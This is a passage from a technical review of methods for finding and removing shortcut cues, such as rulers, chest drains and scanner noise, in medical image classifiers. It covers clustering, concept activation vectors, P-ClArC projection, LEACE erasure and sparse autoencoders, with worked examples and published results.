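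| PTB-XL: 21,837 heart recordings (ECGs) | None examined | Static noise in 50% of recordings with a thickened left ventricle |

In a melanoma network, clustering the pixel heatmaps isolated the images with a black circle, which always surrounds the mole, but left the images with rulers scattered. The ruler images formed a cluster only when researchers compared the contributions of units three quarters of the way through the network instead of heatmaps.

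The team also looked for outlying units instead of outlying images. They treated two units as similar if they mattered for the same images. A person can interpret an unusual group of units by looking at the images for which those units matter most. This revealed units that responded to rulers, plasters, white hairs and a bluish tint. It did not work for the extra brightness in the X-rays, even though clustering the images had found the brightened X-rays easily. No unit stood out, and the example images did not show what the relevant units had in common.

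Looking for outliers relies on the shortcut being unusual. The static noise was in half of the recordings for one diagnosis, and these recordings formed a cluster that looked like normal behaviour. A third method, which sorts predictions into a few typical patterns without requiring any of them to be rare, identified the noise as one of them, but it found no clear pattern for pacemakers.

At least one method found each cue in the study, but the researchers knew in advance what they were looking for. A developer without that knowledge would have to run several methods and interpret every cluster. A doctor has to judge the clusters, because some will come from rare but valid signs of disease, which also produce unusual heatmaps.

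### Using clusters as labels

Clustering could in principle also supply the shortcut labels that many correction methods need. Delzer and Bender tested this under difficult conditions, mostly with 1,000 images per dataset and only ten in the smallest group. They used SpRAy to assign images to groups and measured what share of each group belonged there.

| Images | Shortcut | Share correctly assigned, worst to best group |
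| --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial squares | Background brightness | 82% to 100% |
| Ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63% to 97% |
| Lymph node tissue | Hospital's colour tint | 65% to 99.8% in one version; one class failed in the other |
| Faces, smiling or not | Opacity of a watermark | 20% to 99% in one version; the other failed |
| Faces, blond or not | Gender | No usable groups |

SpRAy put 30 faces in a group that should have had ten, and six of them (the 20%) belonged there. The watermark was in every picture and varied only in opacity, which makes it harder to find than a cue that is either present or absent.

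The failure on lymph node tissue had a different cause. A few images from one hospital had a black bar across part of the picture, and SpRAy grouped the images by the bar instead of by colour. All the images with the bar happened to show healthy tissue, so the bar was itself a potential shortcut. SpRAy had found that shortcut, but it hadn't produced the labels the researchers needed.

Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups. After trying many settings, Delzer and Bender had to draw the boundaries on the maps by hand. They already knew the correct groups, and they doubt that someone who didn't could have found them. Corrections based on these labels were also usually less effective than those based on the true ones. SpRAy therefore seems more useful for suggesting possible shortcuts than for labelling a dataset. A few clear examples from one cluster are enough to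 start estimating a direction.

### Three estimates of the shortcut direction

The original way to compute a CAV is to train a linear classifier, a weighted sum like the toy readout, to distinguish activations with the cue from activations without it. The classifier's weights form the CAV. A simpler option is the difference of means, which is the average activation with the cue minus the average activation without it. A third option, the pattern CAV, is closely related to the difference of means.

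To see how the results can differ, suppose six X-rays all show a pneumothorax and the activation has two numbers. The first number rises with the X-ray's brightness and when a drain is present, while the second rises only with brightness.

| X-ray | No drain | Drain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dark | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Medium | (2, 2) | (3, 2) |
| Bright | (4, 4) | (5, 4) |

Adding a drain always moves the activation by (1, 0). The difference of means is (3, 2) − (2, 2), which is also (1, 0).

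A classifier trained on these six points learns a different direction. The first number alone is a poor drain detector because a bright X-ray without a drain (4) has a higher value than a medium one with a drain (3). When each image with a drain is paired with each image without one, the image with the drain has the higher value in six of nine pairs, an AUROC of 67%. Subtracting the second number cancels out the brightness and leaves exactly 1 for every image with a drain and 0 for every image without. The best classifier therefore has weights proportional to (1, −1), with a negative weight on the second number even though the drain doesn't affect it.

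The direction (1, −1) is clearly better for detecting drains, but it is the wrong one for editing. Projecting out (1, 0) sets the first number to zero, so each X-ray with a drain ends up at the same point as its counterpart without one. Projecting out (1, −1) replaces both numbers with their average. The images without a drain stay where they are, and those with a drain move to (0.5, 0.5), (2.5, 2.5) and (4.5, 4.5), so the drain still raises each number by 0.5. If the readout multiplies the first number by 3 and ignores the second, the drain's effect on the score falls from 3 to 1.5. If it multiplies both by 3, the effect stays at 3.

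The wrong direction also gives misleading results about whether a model relies on the shortcut. A readout that uses only the second number ignores the drain, but moving an activation along (1, −1) still lowers the score. That would suggest that the model treats a drain as evidence against pneumothorax.

### The pattern CAV

Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, proposed the pattern CAV to avoid this problem. A classifier predicts the label from the activation. The pattern CAV reverses this and predicts each number in the activation from the label:

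pattern CAV = cov(*a*, *t*) / var(*t*)

Here *a* is the activation, *t* is 1 for images with the cue and 0 for images without it, cov is the covariance (how much two quantities vary together) and var is the variance. Each entry is the slope of a straight line fitted to one number of the activation as a function of *t*. Because *t* is always 0 or 1, that slope equals the difference of means, so the second and third estimates are the same.

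To test which estimate is closer to the true direction, the team took images of skin, hands and artificial birds and made a version of each with and without a cue. The cue was a timestamp in the skin images and extra brightness in the hand X-rays. The difference between the activations for the two versions shows how far and in which direction the cue moves that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, an older image network, the pattern CAV was closer to the true direction on all three datasets, while the classifier's CAV was better at separating images with the cue from those without it. Rescaling the activations beforehand, which researchers often skip, improved the classifier's CAV, but the pattern CAV was still closer to the true direction.

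The pattern CAV ignores brightness in the example only because images with and without drains are equally bright on average. If the X-rays with drains were each one point brighter, the difference of means would be (2, 1), and an edit would remove some of the brightness along with the drain. The classifier would still give (1, −1). Hospital data could cause the same problem for the pattern CAV, because patients with drains probably differ from other patients in many ways.

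The most important such difference is the disease itself. Delzer and Bender therefore take all the images for a CAV from one class, such as patients with pneumothorax. Otherwise the direction would represent both the drain and the collapsed lung. Images within one class can still differ in other ways, such as how ill the patients are. If the cue is an object that can be pasted into other images, comparing each image with its altered copy avoids most of these differences.

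### Finding more images that contain the cue

A CAV can also help developers correct image labels. Multiplying an image's activation by the CAV, entry by entry, and adding up the results gives a score for how strongly the cue seems to be present. Developers can rank all their images by this score, check the highest-ranked unlabelled ones by eye, correct the labels and compute a better CAV. Pahde and colleagues used classifier CAVs for this because the aim is to detect the cue. In their 2025 study, some of the top-ranked images without a ruler or pacemaker label did show one.

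The table compares the concept activation vector (CAV) with the best single unit in each layer of VGG16, using the AUROC for finding pacemakers in chest X-rays.

| Convolutional layer (of 13) | CAV | Best single unit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 70% | 64% |
| 7 | 91% | 73% |
| 10 | 98% | 91% |
| 13 | 96% | 79% |

The CAV did better than the best unit in most of the comparisons, and AUROC understates the difference when the cue is rare. For plasters at layer 10, AUROC was 100% for the CAV and 94% for the best unit. Average precision, which drops when false hits rank near the top, was 100% for the CAV and 29% for the unit, so someone checking the unit's top-ranked images would have had to discard many of them.

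There were exceptions, such as a single unit in the last block of ResNet50, another common image network, that found pacemakers with an AUROC of 99%, against 95% for the CAV. So a single unit sometimes detects a shortcut well, but a developer can't count on it. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to obtain features dedicated to one concept.

Running LRP backwards from the CAV score, instead of from the diagnosis, produces a heatmap of where the cue is. For timestamps, the highlighted area overlapped with the true area by up to 68%. For the black circle, the overlap was at most 16% because the networks responded only to its border. The best layer for locating the cue within an image was not always the best layer for finding the images that contain it.

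### Choosing the layer

Pacemakers were hard to detect at layer 4 and easy at layer 10. This makes sense if early layers respond to simple properties such as colours and edges, and later ones combine them into objects. The extra brightness was detectable with an AUROC of 100% at every layer tested. Using SpRAy, Delzer and Bender similarly found that background brightness produced the clearest clusters at an intermediate layer, while more complex cues usually required one of the last two layers.

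Pedersen and colleagues looked for this pattern in MedCLIP, a model trained on chest X-rays and their reports. They froze its image encoder, attached 17 readouts at successive depths and trained each to detect disease. They then compared the readouts' confidence (how far their predictions were from 50%) for patients with and without drains.

Confidence was low for all groups up to the thirteenth of 16 blocks, then rose most for patients with pneumothorax. Among patients without pneumothorax, it stayed higher for those with a drain. The researchers see this as consistent with earlier experiments on artificial shortcuts by Boland and colleagues, in which a red square affected the later layers and noise across the whole image affected the earlier ones.

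This is weak evidence about drains, because the readouts detected disease rather than drains. Confidence would also rise in late layers if the lung edge becomes recognisable there. The evidence on scanners is weaker still. In a Spanish dataset, confidence in pneumothorax predictions jumped at the third block, as it might if the model were using scanner noise. But one of the two manufacturers had only four test images showing a pneumothorax, and its images also have an "R" marker in the corner, which is a local cue.

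Local cues don't always appear in late layers. In Pahde and colleagues' results, CAVs detected plasters and rulers almost perfectly at layer 4 of VGG16, although both are local objects. Many of the plasters are brightly coloured, and a ruler is a row of regular lines, so early layers may be enough to detect them. The layer at which a cue becomes detectable probably depends more on how complicated the cue looks than on how much of the image it covers. Developers have to try several layers and compare them on held-out images.

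### Testing for suspected cues from activations alone

Tracing relevance through a network requires access to its layers, but a hospital that uses a company's foundation model may receive only the final activations. Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues (2026) present *ShortKit-ML*, a software toolkit for this situation. It includes more than 20 detectors, and they tested 13 on activations alone. Some detectors test whether a patient characteristic can be predicted from the activations, some cluster the activations, and others compare error rates between groups. The toolkit counts how many detectors flag a possible shortcut.

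The team applied it to seven encoders on 2,000 X-rays from CheXpert and to four encoders on about 1,500 from MIMIC-CXR, another public collection.

| Characteristic | CheXpert, all 13 detectors | CheXpert, 10 detectors | MIMIC-CXR, all 13 detectors | MIMIC-CXR, 10 detectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sex | 6–8 | 3–5 | 5–6 | 2–3 |
| Age | 6–7 | 3–4 | 5 | 2 |
| Race | 6–7 | 3–4 | 5 | 2 |

The columns for ten detectors leave out three that also raised an alarm on every set of artificial activations containing no shortcut. The lower counts are preferable, as the researchers recommend. Requiring at least seven of 12 detectors to agree eliminated false alarms on artificial data, but none of the MIMIC-CXR results in the table would meet that threshold.

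Simple linear readouts identified sex very reliably but missed race. Cajas and colleagues suggest that the encoders represent race in a more distributed way than a linear readout can detect. If so, no single direction would capture it, and a CAV would miss it too. But the evidence is thin. Of the five detectors that most often raised an alarm on the X-rays, three are the unreliable ones, and a fourth also gave constant false alarms on artificial activations with 512 numbers, the largest size tested, so only the fifth, a clustering method, is left as support.

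The toolkit also needs labels for every characteristic it tests, so it can only check for cues that someone already suspects. An alarm means that the encoder represents the characteristic, but a diagnosis may not rely on it.

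## Subtracting a shortcut direction from the activations

Once a developer has estimated a shortcut direction, the simplest way to use it is projection. The standard version is Projective Class Artifact Compensation (P-ClArC), one of two corrections introduced in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*. The other correction instead adds the shortcut signal to images of every class and trains the network further, so that the shortcut no longer separates the classes. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* tested its methods on coloured digits, everyday photographs, faces and the ISIC 2019 skin images, some of which contain coloured plasters. Its team also labelled which skin images contain plasters, and Pahde and colleagues later reused those labels.

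### Deriving the edit

Let *z* be the activation of an image, *v* the shortcut direction scaled to length 1, and *m* the mean activation of clean images (those without the shortcut). Then *v* · *z* is the image's coordinate along *v*, and *v*(*v* · *z*) is the part of the activation that lies along *v*. Subtracting that part from *z* sets the coordinate to zero.

Zero can be a strange value, however. If clean images have an average coordinate of 5, the readout has rarely or never received an activation with a coordinate of 0, and its output may be unreliable. P-ClArC therefore puts the clean average back:

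*z*′ = *z* − *v*(*v* · *z*) + *v*(*v* · *m*)

Since *v* · *v* = 1, the new coordinate is *v* · *z*′ = *v* · *z* − *v* · *z* + *v* · *m* = *v* · *m*. Every image has this same coordinate along *v*, so the readout can't use it to tell images apart. The parts of the activation at right angles to *v* stay the same. A clean image's activation moves only by the difference between its own coordinate and the clean average, which is small if clean images vary little along *v*.

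If the readout is a single layer with weights *w* and constant *b*, the score after the edit is

*w* · *z*′ + *b* = (*w* − *v*(*w* · *v*)) · *z* + *b* + (*w* · *v*)(*v* · *m*)

The right-hand side is an ordinary readout with different weights and a different constant, so editing the activations of such a model is equivalent to editing its readout weights in this way.

### When the model needs retraining as well

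When an image contains the shortcut, P-ClArC sets its coordinate along the shortcut direction to that of a typical clean image. This helps only if the model classifies clean images well. In a case Delzer and Bender describe, some training images of one class have a watermark and none of the other class do. The network has learned to classify images without watermarks correctly, and it fails only when a watermark appears on an image of the other class. P-ClArC prevents these errors without further training.

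Chest drains are harder, because the detector does badly on patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain. Projection makes the treated patients look like these untreated ones, so the toy detector missed every pneumothorax after that edit. Putting back the clean average can't prevent this, because the detector fails at that value.

The developer has to retrain the readout after inserting the projection. Delzer and Bender warn that the encoder must stay frozen during retraining. Otherwise it may learn to represent the shortcut along a different direction, which the projection doesn't remove.

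### Collateral damage

The formula removes everything along *v*, including any diagnostic information. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first for the disease and the second for the shortcut, and *m* = (0, 0). An image has the activation *z* = (2, 3).

With the correct direction, *v* = (0, 1), the coordinate is 3. Subtracting 3 × (0, 1) leaves (2, 0), removing the shortcut without changing the disease signal.

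Suppose the estimate is off by 37 degrees, so that *v* = (0.6, 0.8). The coordinate along *v* is 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 3 = 3.6. Subtracting 3.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (2.16, 2.88) leaves (−0.16, 0.12), which loses the disease signal.

As in the toy model, subtracting the wrong direction also harms images that never contained the shortcut. A clean image of a patient with the same disease, (2, 0), becomes (1.28, −0.96). It loses some of its disease signal and gains a negative shortcut value, which further lowers the disease score if the readout relies on the shortcut.

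Bareeva, Dreyer and colleagues (2024) explain in *Reactive Model Correction* that P-ClArC avoids such damage only if adding the shortcut to an image moves the image's activation along *v* and the network represents everything else at right angles to *v*. But they found that the directions of shortcuts overlap strongly with those of other features.

To check the direction, they pasted light reflections onto skin images and measured the cosine similarity between the resulting change in activations and each of several estimates of *v*. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.

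| How the team estimated the direction | From images with and without a pasted reflection | From existing images with and without reflections |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pattern CAV (difference of means) | 0.617 | 0.469 |
| Classifier's CAV | 0.343 | 0.328 |

If the similarity is *c*, projecting out *v* reduces the shortcut's shift to √(1 − *c*²) of its original length. Even the best estimate in the table leaves 79%, and the pattern CAV from existing images leaves 88%.

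Those percentages probably make projection look worse than it is. A pasted reflection also hides what is beneath it, so the change in a single image's activation includes more than the reflection. Most of what remains may also have little effect on the readout. In an activation with only two numbers, any error in *v* affects the disease signal, but in one with hundreds, the error can lie along directions that barely affect the diagnosis. The damage from a projection therefore has to be measured on the model's predictions.

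### Editing only the images that contain the shortcut

Bareeva and colleagues proposed a reactive version of P-ClArC to protect clean images. The model first processes the image as usual. If a chosen condition is met, the readout runs again on the edited activation; otherwise, the original prediction stands. The condition can be a doctor's decision, a detector (such as a CAV) finding the shortcut in the image, or a heatmap showing that the shortcut contributed to the prediction.

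In the two-number example, the clean image (2, 0) now keeps its activation. The image with the shortcut, (2, 3), still becomes (−0.16, 0.12) if *v* is wrong. The reactive version therefore limits the unintended damage to patients whose images contain the shortcut or seem to. If the detector misses the shortcut in an image, that image goes uncorrected.

Another option is to apply the edit only when the model predicts a particular class. Bareeva and colleagues give the example of a network that recognises horses partly by the striped hurdles they jump over. Removing the hurdle direction also suppresses stripes, which the network needs to recognise zebras, so the edit should apply only when the network predicts "horse". A chest X-ray model that reports both pneumothorax and misplaced tubes would have the same problem, because chest drains are a shortcut for detecting pneumothorax but the model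 needs to recognise them to report misplaced ones.

SpuFix, a related method that Pahde and colleagues describe, removes the component along the unwanted direction only where that component would raise the score for the class in question.

Images can contain several shortcuts at once, such as a ruler and ink. If the columns of a matrix *V* are their directions, the edit becomes

*z*′ = *z* − *V*(*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹*V*ᵀ(*z* − *m*)

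where *m* is now the mean of images that contain none of the shortcuts. The factor (*V*ᵀ*V*)⁻¹ corrects for overlap between the directions, so that the edit doesn't subtract a shared component twice. Each additional shortcut costs the activation another dimension, and with it whatever diagnostic information lies there. The reactive version reduces this cost by removing only the shortcuts found in the image at hand.

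### Results on skin, endoscopy and chest images

Pahde and colleagues compared the two versions on networks trained with their artificial shortcuts, each added to images of only one class. They measured accuracy on clean test images and on test images of every class with the shortcut added. Before any edit, a ResNet50 trained with black circles added to melanoma images mislabelled 85% of other skin growths as melanoma when their images also had a circle.

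The table shows ResNet50's accuracy before and after the edits.

| Images and shortcut | Test images | No edit | Plain P-ClArC | Reactive P-ClArC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin, black circle | Clean | 87% | 82% | 87% |
| | With shortcut | 28% | 59% | 60% |
| Endoscopy, timestamp | Clean | 97% | 83% | 97% |
| | With shortcut | 62% | 92% | 92% |
| Chest X-ray, brightness | Clean | 81% | 72% | 81% |
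| | With shortcut | 44% | 76% | 76% |

Both versions recovered about 30 points on images with the shortcut. On clean images, plain projection lost 5 to 14 points, while the reactive version lost none. Pahde and colleagues say that all their corrections maintain high accuracy on clean images, which overstates how well plain projection did.

The plain version's accuracy differed between the two test sets, at 82% versus 59% on skin images and 83% versus 92% on endoscopy images. If the shortcut shifted activations exactly along *v*, an image and its copy with the shortcut would end up at the same point after projection, and accuracy would be equal on both sets. So either the estimated directions were inexact or the shortcuts changed the activations in ways that no single direction can capture.

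The choice of network mattered even more. In VGG16, plain projection cut accuracy on clean skin images from 85% to 42%, which the researchers attribute to damage to features other than the shortcut. The reactive version kept it at 84%. On skin images with the circle, both versions raised accuracy from 25% to just under 60%.

In a vision transformer (ViT), a newer design that processes an image as a set of patches, both versions had little effect. Accuracy on clean images didn't change. On images with the shortcut, plain projection raised accuracy from 27% to 30% for skin, from 42% to 43% for endoscopy and from 25% to 32% for X-rays. CAVs in the last layer detected all three shortcuts reliably, with an AUROC of at least 97%, and the edit reduced the sensitivity of the skin prediction to movement along the shortcut direction from 1.47 to 0.42. The most likely explanation for the small gains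 is therefore that the shortcut reached the prediction mostly by other routes.

Projection worked best on heart recordings (ECGs) with static noise added to half of the training examples of one diagnosis. Noise in the test recordings caused false alarms for that diagnosis in 43% of cases before the edit and 2% after it, and accuracy on clean recordings stayed at 96%. The plain version did as well as the reactive one here.

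Pahde and colleagues point out that projection can stop a network from using a bad strategy but can't teach it a better one. Further training with a penalty on the same direction raised ResNet50's accuracy on images with the shortcut to 76% for skin, 96% for endoscopy and 79% for X-rays, at least as good as projection in each case.

All the shortcuts in these tests were artificial, and in the imaging datasets at least 80% of the affected class didn't have them. The networks were therefore trained on many examples of the disease without the shortcut, as in Delzer and Bender's watermark case. If most pneumothorax patients in the training X-rays have a drain, the network has far fewer examples without one to learn from, so projection alone would probably help less.

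### Removing everything a linear classifier can read

After a developer projects out a single CAV, a new classifier may still detect the shortcut from the remaining activations. Two methods rule this out for linear classifiers.

Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) trains a linear classifier to detect the shortcut, projects the classifier's direction out of the activations, and repeats both steps on the result until a new linear classifier does no better than guessing.

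INLP can remove other information along with the shortcut, as it does with the six X-rays used earlier to compare estimates of the direction. In that example, brightness raises both numbers of the activation and a drain raises only the first. INLP first projects out the classifier's direction, (1, −1), which leaves the drain raising both numbers by 0.5. A new classifier can still do slightly better than guessing, so INLP projects out the remaining direction too. All six X-rays then have the same activation, so neither the drain nor the brightness can be read from it.

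Real activations have far more dimensions, but subtracting directions from them can still remove features the model needs for its task. Bareeva and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental evidence that INLP can do this.

Least-squares concept erasure (LEACE) needs only one step. For a single shortcut that is either present or absent, its formula is

*z*′ = *z* − *δ*(*u* · (*z* − *μ*))

Here *μ* is the mean activation of all images and *δ* is the difference of means. The vector *u* is the least-squares linear detector of the shortcut, scaled so that *u* · *δ* = 1. It is given by *u* = *Σ*⁻¹*δ* / (*δ* · *Σ*⁻¹*δ*), where *Σ* is the covariance matrix of the activations.

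P-ClArC uses the same vector to measure the shortcut and to remove it. LEACE measures it with *u* and removes it along *δ*, so it can use the best direction for each step. For the six X-rays, *δ* = (1, 0), *u* = (1, −1) and *μ* = (2.5, 2). For the dark X-ray with a drain, (1, 0), *u* · (*z* − *μ*) is 0.5, so it moves to (0.5, 0). For the dark one without a drain, (0, 0), it is −0.5, so that X-ray moves to the same point. The medium pair ends up at (2.5, 2) and the bright pair at (4.5, 4). X-rays with and without a drain now have the same activations at each brightness, and both numbers still rise with brightness.

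After the edit, the difference between the two group means is *δ* − *δ*(*u* · *δ*) = *δ* − *δ* = 0, so any weighted sum of the activation's numbers has the same average with and without the shortcut. Under the usual training losses, no linear classifier can then do better at predicting the shortcut than one that gives every image the same score. P-ClArC also equalises the means if *v* points along *δ*, but it would erase the brightness from the first number in the example. Among linear edits that give this guarantee, LEACE changes the activations least, measured by the average squared distance they move.

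The guarantee holds exactly only for the images used to compute the edit, and a poor choice of images can make the edit remove information needed for the diagnosis. In the invented hospital, pneumothorax and drains occur together so often that a classifier that detected every pneumothorax from the lung alone would also predict the drain correctly in 970 of 1,000 X-rays. An edit that prevents every linear classifier from predicting the drain in these images would therefore also prevent them from detecting the pneumothorax reliably.

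Developers can avoid this by computing the edit on images in which the shortcut is unrelated to the disease. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) estimated a drain direction from 600 chest X-rays, 150 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain. They then trained single-layer readouts on a frozen encoder, using 1,152 other X-rays in which every patient with a pneumothorax had a drain and nobody else did.

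Worst-group accuracy was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on balanced data. Erasing the drain from the activations closed most of that gap, even though the training labels did not separate the disease from the drain. The result is imprecise because each test group had only 25 patients, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four points. The readout is also far from a usable detector, since even after balanced training it was wrong on 44% of the worst group.

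This setup suits linear erasure. A single-layer readout is itself a linear classifier, so it can't use information that no linear classifier can read.

### What survives linear erasure

The guarantee does not cover readouts with several layers. Suppose images without a shortcut have the activations (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and images with it have (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both groups have a mean of (0, 0), so LEACE would leave them unchanged, and no single weighted sum separates them. But the product of the two numbers is always 1 without the shortcut and −1 with it, so a readout with several layers can still detect the shortcut.

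One ordinary network layer can recover the shortcut. Many networks use units that output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. If one such unit receives the sum of the two numbers and another receives minus the sum, their outputs add up to 2 for every image without the shortcut and 0 for every image with it. A linear classifier in the next layer can then detect the shortcut again.

Fel and colleagues observed this in an experiment on bird images, not medical images. They made a version of Waterbirds with 2,066 training images, in which water birds always appear against water and land birds against land. They trained DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, on this dataset while using LEACE to remove background information from the activations at layer 9. They then tested how well different probes could recover the background from those activations.

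| Reader of the background at layer 9, after LEACE | AUROC |
| --- | --- |
| Original background direction | 44% |
| New linear classifier | 59% |
| Nonlinear classifier | Over 98% |

Two layers later, linear classifiers could again identify the background. The average activation at layer 9 was the same for both backgrounds, as LEACE requires, but how the activation values varied together still depended on the background, as in the example with matching and opposite signs.

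Erasing the background at the last layer turned out differently. There, even the nonlinear classifier could no longer recover it.

The experiment was an extreme case because the background predicted the label perfectly and all the weights were free to change, so training rewarded the network for getting around the erasure. Fel and colleagues find in their theoretical analysis that some nonlinear trace exists in every layer of this kind, and that training strengthens it when a developer keeps updating the erasure. A network whose weights stay fixed is not trained to get around the erasure, so it may use the trace less. Even so, if a linear classifier can't find the shortcut, that is weak evidence that an edit in the middle of a network has worked.

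### Cues whose effect outlasts their removal

An edit can also come too late. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, studied how long changing the activations at a visual cue's location can still undo the cue's effect. Their images, also non-medical, came from Waterbirds and UrbanCars, a set of car pictures with two shortcuts: the scene behind the car and an object that often appears with it.

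For each image they made a copy without the cue and ran both through the same network. At one layer at a time, they replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the copy, let the network finish, and calculated how much of the cue's effect had disappeared:

share removed = (original score − score after replacement) / (original score − score of the copy)

If the original score is 5, the copy scores 2, and the replacement brings the score to 2.6, the edit has removed 2.4 of the 3 points between the original and the copy, or 80%.

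In early layers, the replacement undid most of the effect. In later layers, the difference between the two runs spread beyond the cue's location, until replacing the activations at that location hardly changed the prediction. Wang and Lu call this point lock-in. Depending on the dataset and the network, 86% to 93% of the cues reached lock-in, at a median of 57% to 66% of the way through the layers. The best edit before lock-in gave a worst-group accuracy 6.1 to 8.6 points higher than the best edit after it.

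The depth varied considerably between images, so the researchers trained a small extra network to choose the layer for each one. A second component fills in what the activations at the cue's location would have been without the cue. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ResNet-50 and a vision transformer.

| Method | Waterbirds | UrbanCars |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | 75.8% | 47.7% |
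| Removing the cue from the picture | 85.7% | 63.8% |
| Editing at the best single layer | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Editing at a layer chosen for each image | 93.8% | 77.3% |

Editing the activations produced most of the improvement, and choosing the layer for each image added 2.4 to 3.4 points. The method requires a mask showing where the cue is and, for training, copies of the images without the cue. Developers could supply both for a ruler or a drain, but not easily for a scanner signature that covers the whole image.

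Lock-in doesn't limit P-ClArC or LEACE in the same way, because they can remove a direction wherever in the image it occurs. But once a cue has spread, the network may have combined it with other features, so a single direction may no longer capture its effect.

This makes it harder to choose a layer, because a CAV may not find the cue reliably until late in the network. In Pahde and colleagues' tests on VGG16, CAVs detected pacemakers fairly well at layer 7 but best at layer 10 of 13. Nobody has tested whether pacemakers lock in at about the same depth as the cues in the bird and car pictures. If they do, they would lock in around layer 8, before CAVs detect them best, and layer 7 might be the best compromise for a local edit. A linear erasure is safest just before the readout, where no later layers can rebuild the cue.

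## Switching off sparse features and image regions

Projection and LEACE require a developer to estimate a shortcut direction from labelled images. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns thousands of directions from unlabelled activations, and the developer then looks for those that represent the shortcut and switches them off. Another kind of edit reduces activations in the parts of an image where the network seems to detect the shortcut.

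### How a sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation

An SAE has an encoder and a decoder of its own, separate from the encoder of the imaging model. In the version that Witte and colleagues used for EXPOSE, they are

*h* = ReLU(*W*(*z* − *c*) + *b*)

*ẑ* = *Dh* + *c*

Here *z* is the activation, *h* is the list of feature values and *ẑ* is the reconstructed activation. *W* and *D* are matrices of weights, *b* and *c* are lists of constants, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Each column of *D* is the direction of one feature, so the reconstruction is a constant plus each feature's direction multiplied by its value. Training adjusts the weights and constants to minimise

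‖*ẑ* − *z*‖² + *λ*(*h*₁ + *h*₂ + … + *hₙ*)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises large feature values, which pushes most of them to zero, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. Some SAEs drop the penalty and instead keep only a fixed number of the largest values, such as 30. The loss contains no term for diseases or shortcuts, so a feature is not guaranteed to stand for something a person would recognise. After training, researchers work out what a feature represents by looking at the images that activate it most, or by having a language model describe them.

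To switch off feature *j*, a developer sets *hⱼ* to zero before decoding. This subtracts *hⱼdⱼ* from the reconstruction, where *dⱼ* is the feature's direction.

Such an edit can separate cues whose directions overlap. In the earlier toy example, the drain shifted activations along (0.6, 0.8), and projecting out that direction cut an untreated patient's edge number from 1 to 0.64. Suppose an SAE has learned a feature with direction (1, 0) for the lung edge and one with direction (0.6, 0.8) for the drain, and its encoder computes

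edge feature = first number − 0.75 × second number

drain feature = 1.25 × second number

A treated patient with a collapsed lung has the activation (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8), so both features equal 1. Switching off the drain feature leaves (1, 0), the activation of an untreated patient with the same disease. The untreated patient's drain feature is already 0, so the edit doesn't change that patient's activation.

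LEACE would also separate these two cues if the developer computed it on suitable images, but an SAE has two advantages. Switching off a feature that is already zero in clean images doesn't affect them, so an SAE doesn't need the separate detector that reactive P-ClArC does. An SAE can also have far more features than the activation has dimensions, because only a few are active at once. For example, it could have separate features for blue, green and orange plasters, whereas a CAV would average them into one direction.

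### What can go wrong

The reconstruction is never perfect, so the readout loses some information even if the developer switches nothing off. Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, measured this loss on 909,873 CT and MRI images. They trained SAEs with 32 different settings on each of two foundation models, the medical model BiomedParse and the general-purpose model DINOv3. The reconstructions reproduced 89% to 94% of the variance in BiomedParse's activations and 65% to 84% in DINOv3's. With the best settings, readouts that identified anatomy from the sparse features kept 90.2% of the original performance for BiomedParse and 93.0% for DINOv3.

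The model with the poorer reconstructions therefore lost less. Wesp and colleagues also trained SAEs on a network with random weights, and some of these reproduced more than 90% of the variance even though the activations were of little use for identifying anatomy. So a good reconstruction doesn't show that the useful information has survived. The scans contained only normal anatomy, and the loss may be larger for faint signs of disease.

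A developer can avoid the reconstruction loss by subtracting *hⱼdⱼ* from the original activation instead of from the reconstruction. That keeps everything the SAE failed to capture, which may include part of the shortcut.

A second problem is that one cue may be split over many features. If a developer switches off the features for blue and green plasters but misses the one for orange plasters, the model can still use the orange ones. Some features also mix cues. Switching off a feature that responds to both drains and lung edges also removes useful information about lung edges, while leaving it on keeps part of the shortcut.

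### Choosing which features to switch off

The editing studies below all used medical images, and some also used photographs of birds or faces. They differ mainly in how they find the shortcut's features.

The simplest way to choose which features to switch off is to ask an expert. In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 2,048 features on tissue slides from two public collections, Camelyon16 (breast cancer spread to lymph nodes) and PANDA (prostate cancer). Only 74 features were ever active, few enough to examine all of them with a pathologist. Five represented artefacts. Of the ten features that contributed most to predictions on PANDA, three represented blurred areas or tissue edges, which have no diagnostic meaning.

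The team set these features to zero and retrained its classifier, ProtoMIL. On Camelyon16, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.6% while the AUROC fell from 91.8% to 91.3%. On PANDA, accuracy stayed at 91.6% and the AUROC fell from 97.0% to 96.4%. Performance therefore changed little, but the test slides came from the same collections as the training slides, so the experiment can't show whether the classifier became more reliable on slides from other collections. The pathologist judged that 75% of the features found in Camelyon16 and 86% of those in PANDA captured a single tissue feature. Some of the others may still carry traces of the artefacts.

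A small set of labelled images can narrow tens of thousands of features down to a number that an expert can review. In *Dissecting and directing pathology foundation models* (2026), Kim, Kaczmarzyk and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on more than 120 million tissue patches from 32 types of cancer. The SAE converts the 1,280 numbers that the foundation model Virchow2 computes for each patch into 40,960 features, of which 30 are active at a time.

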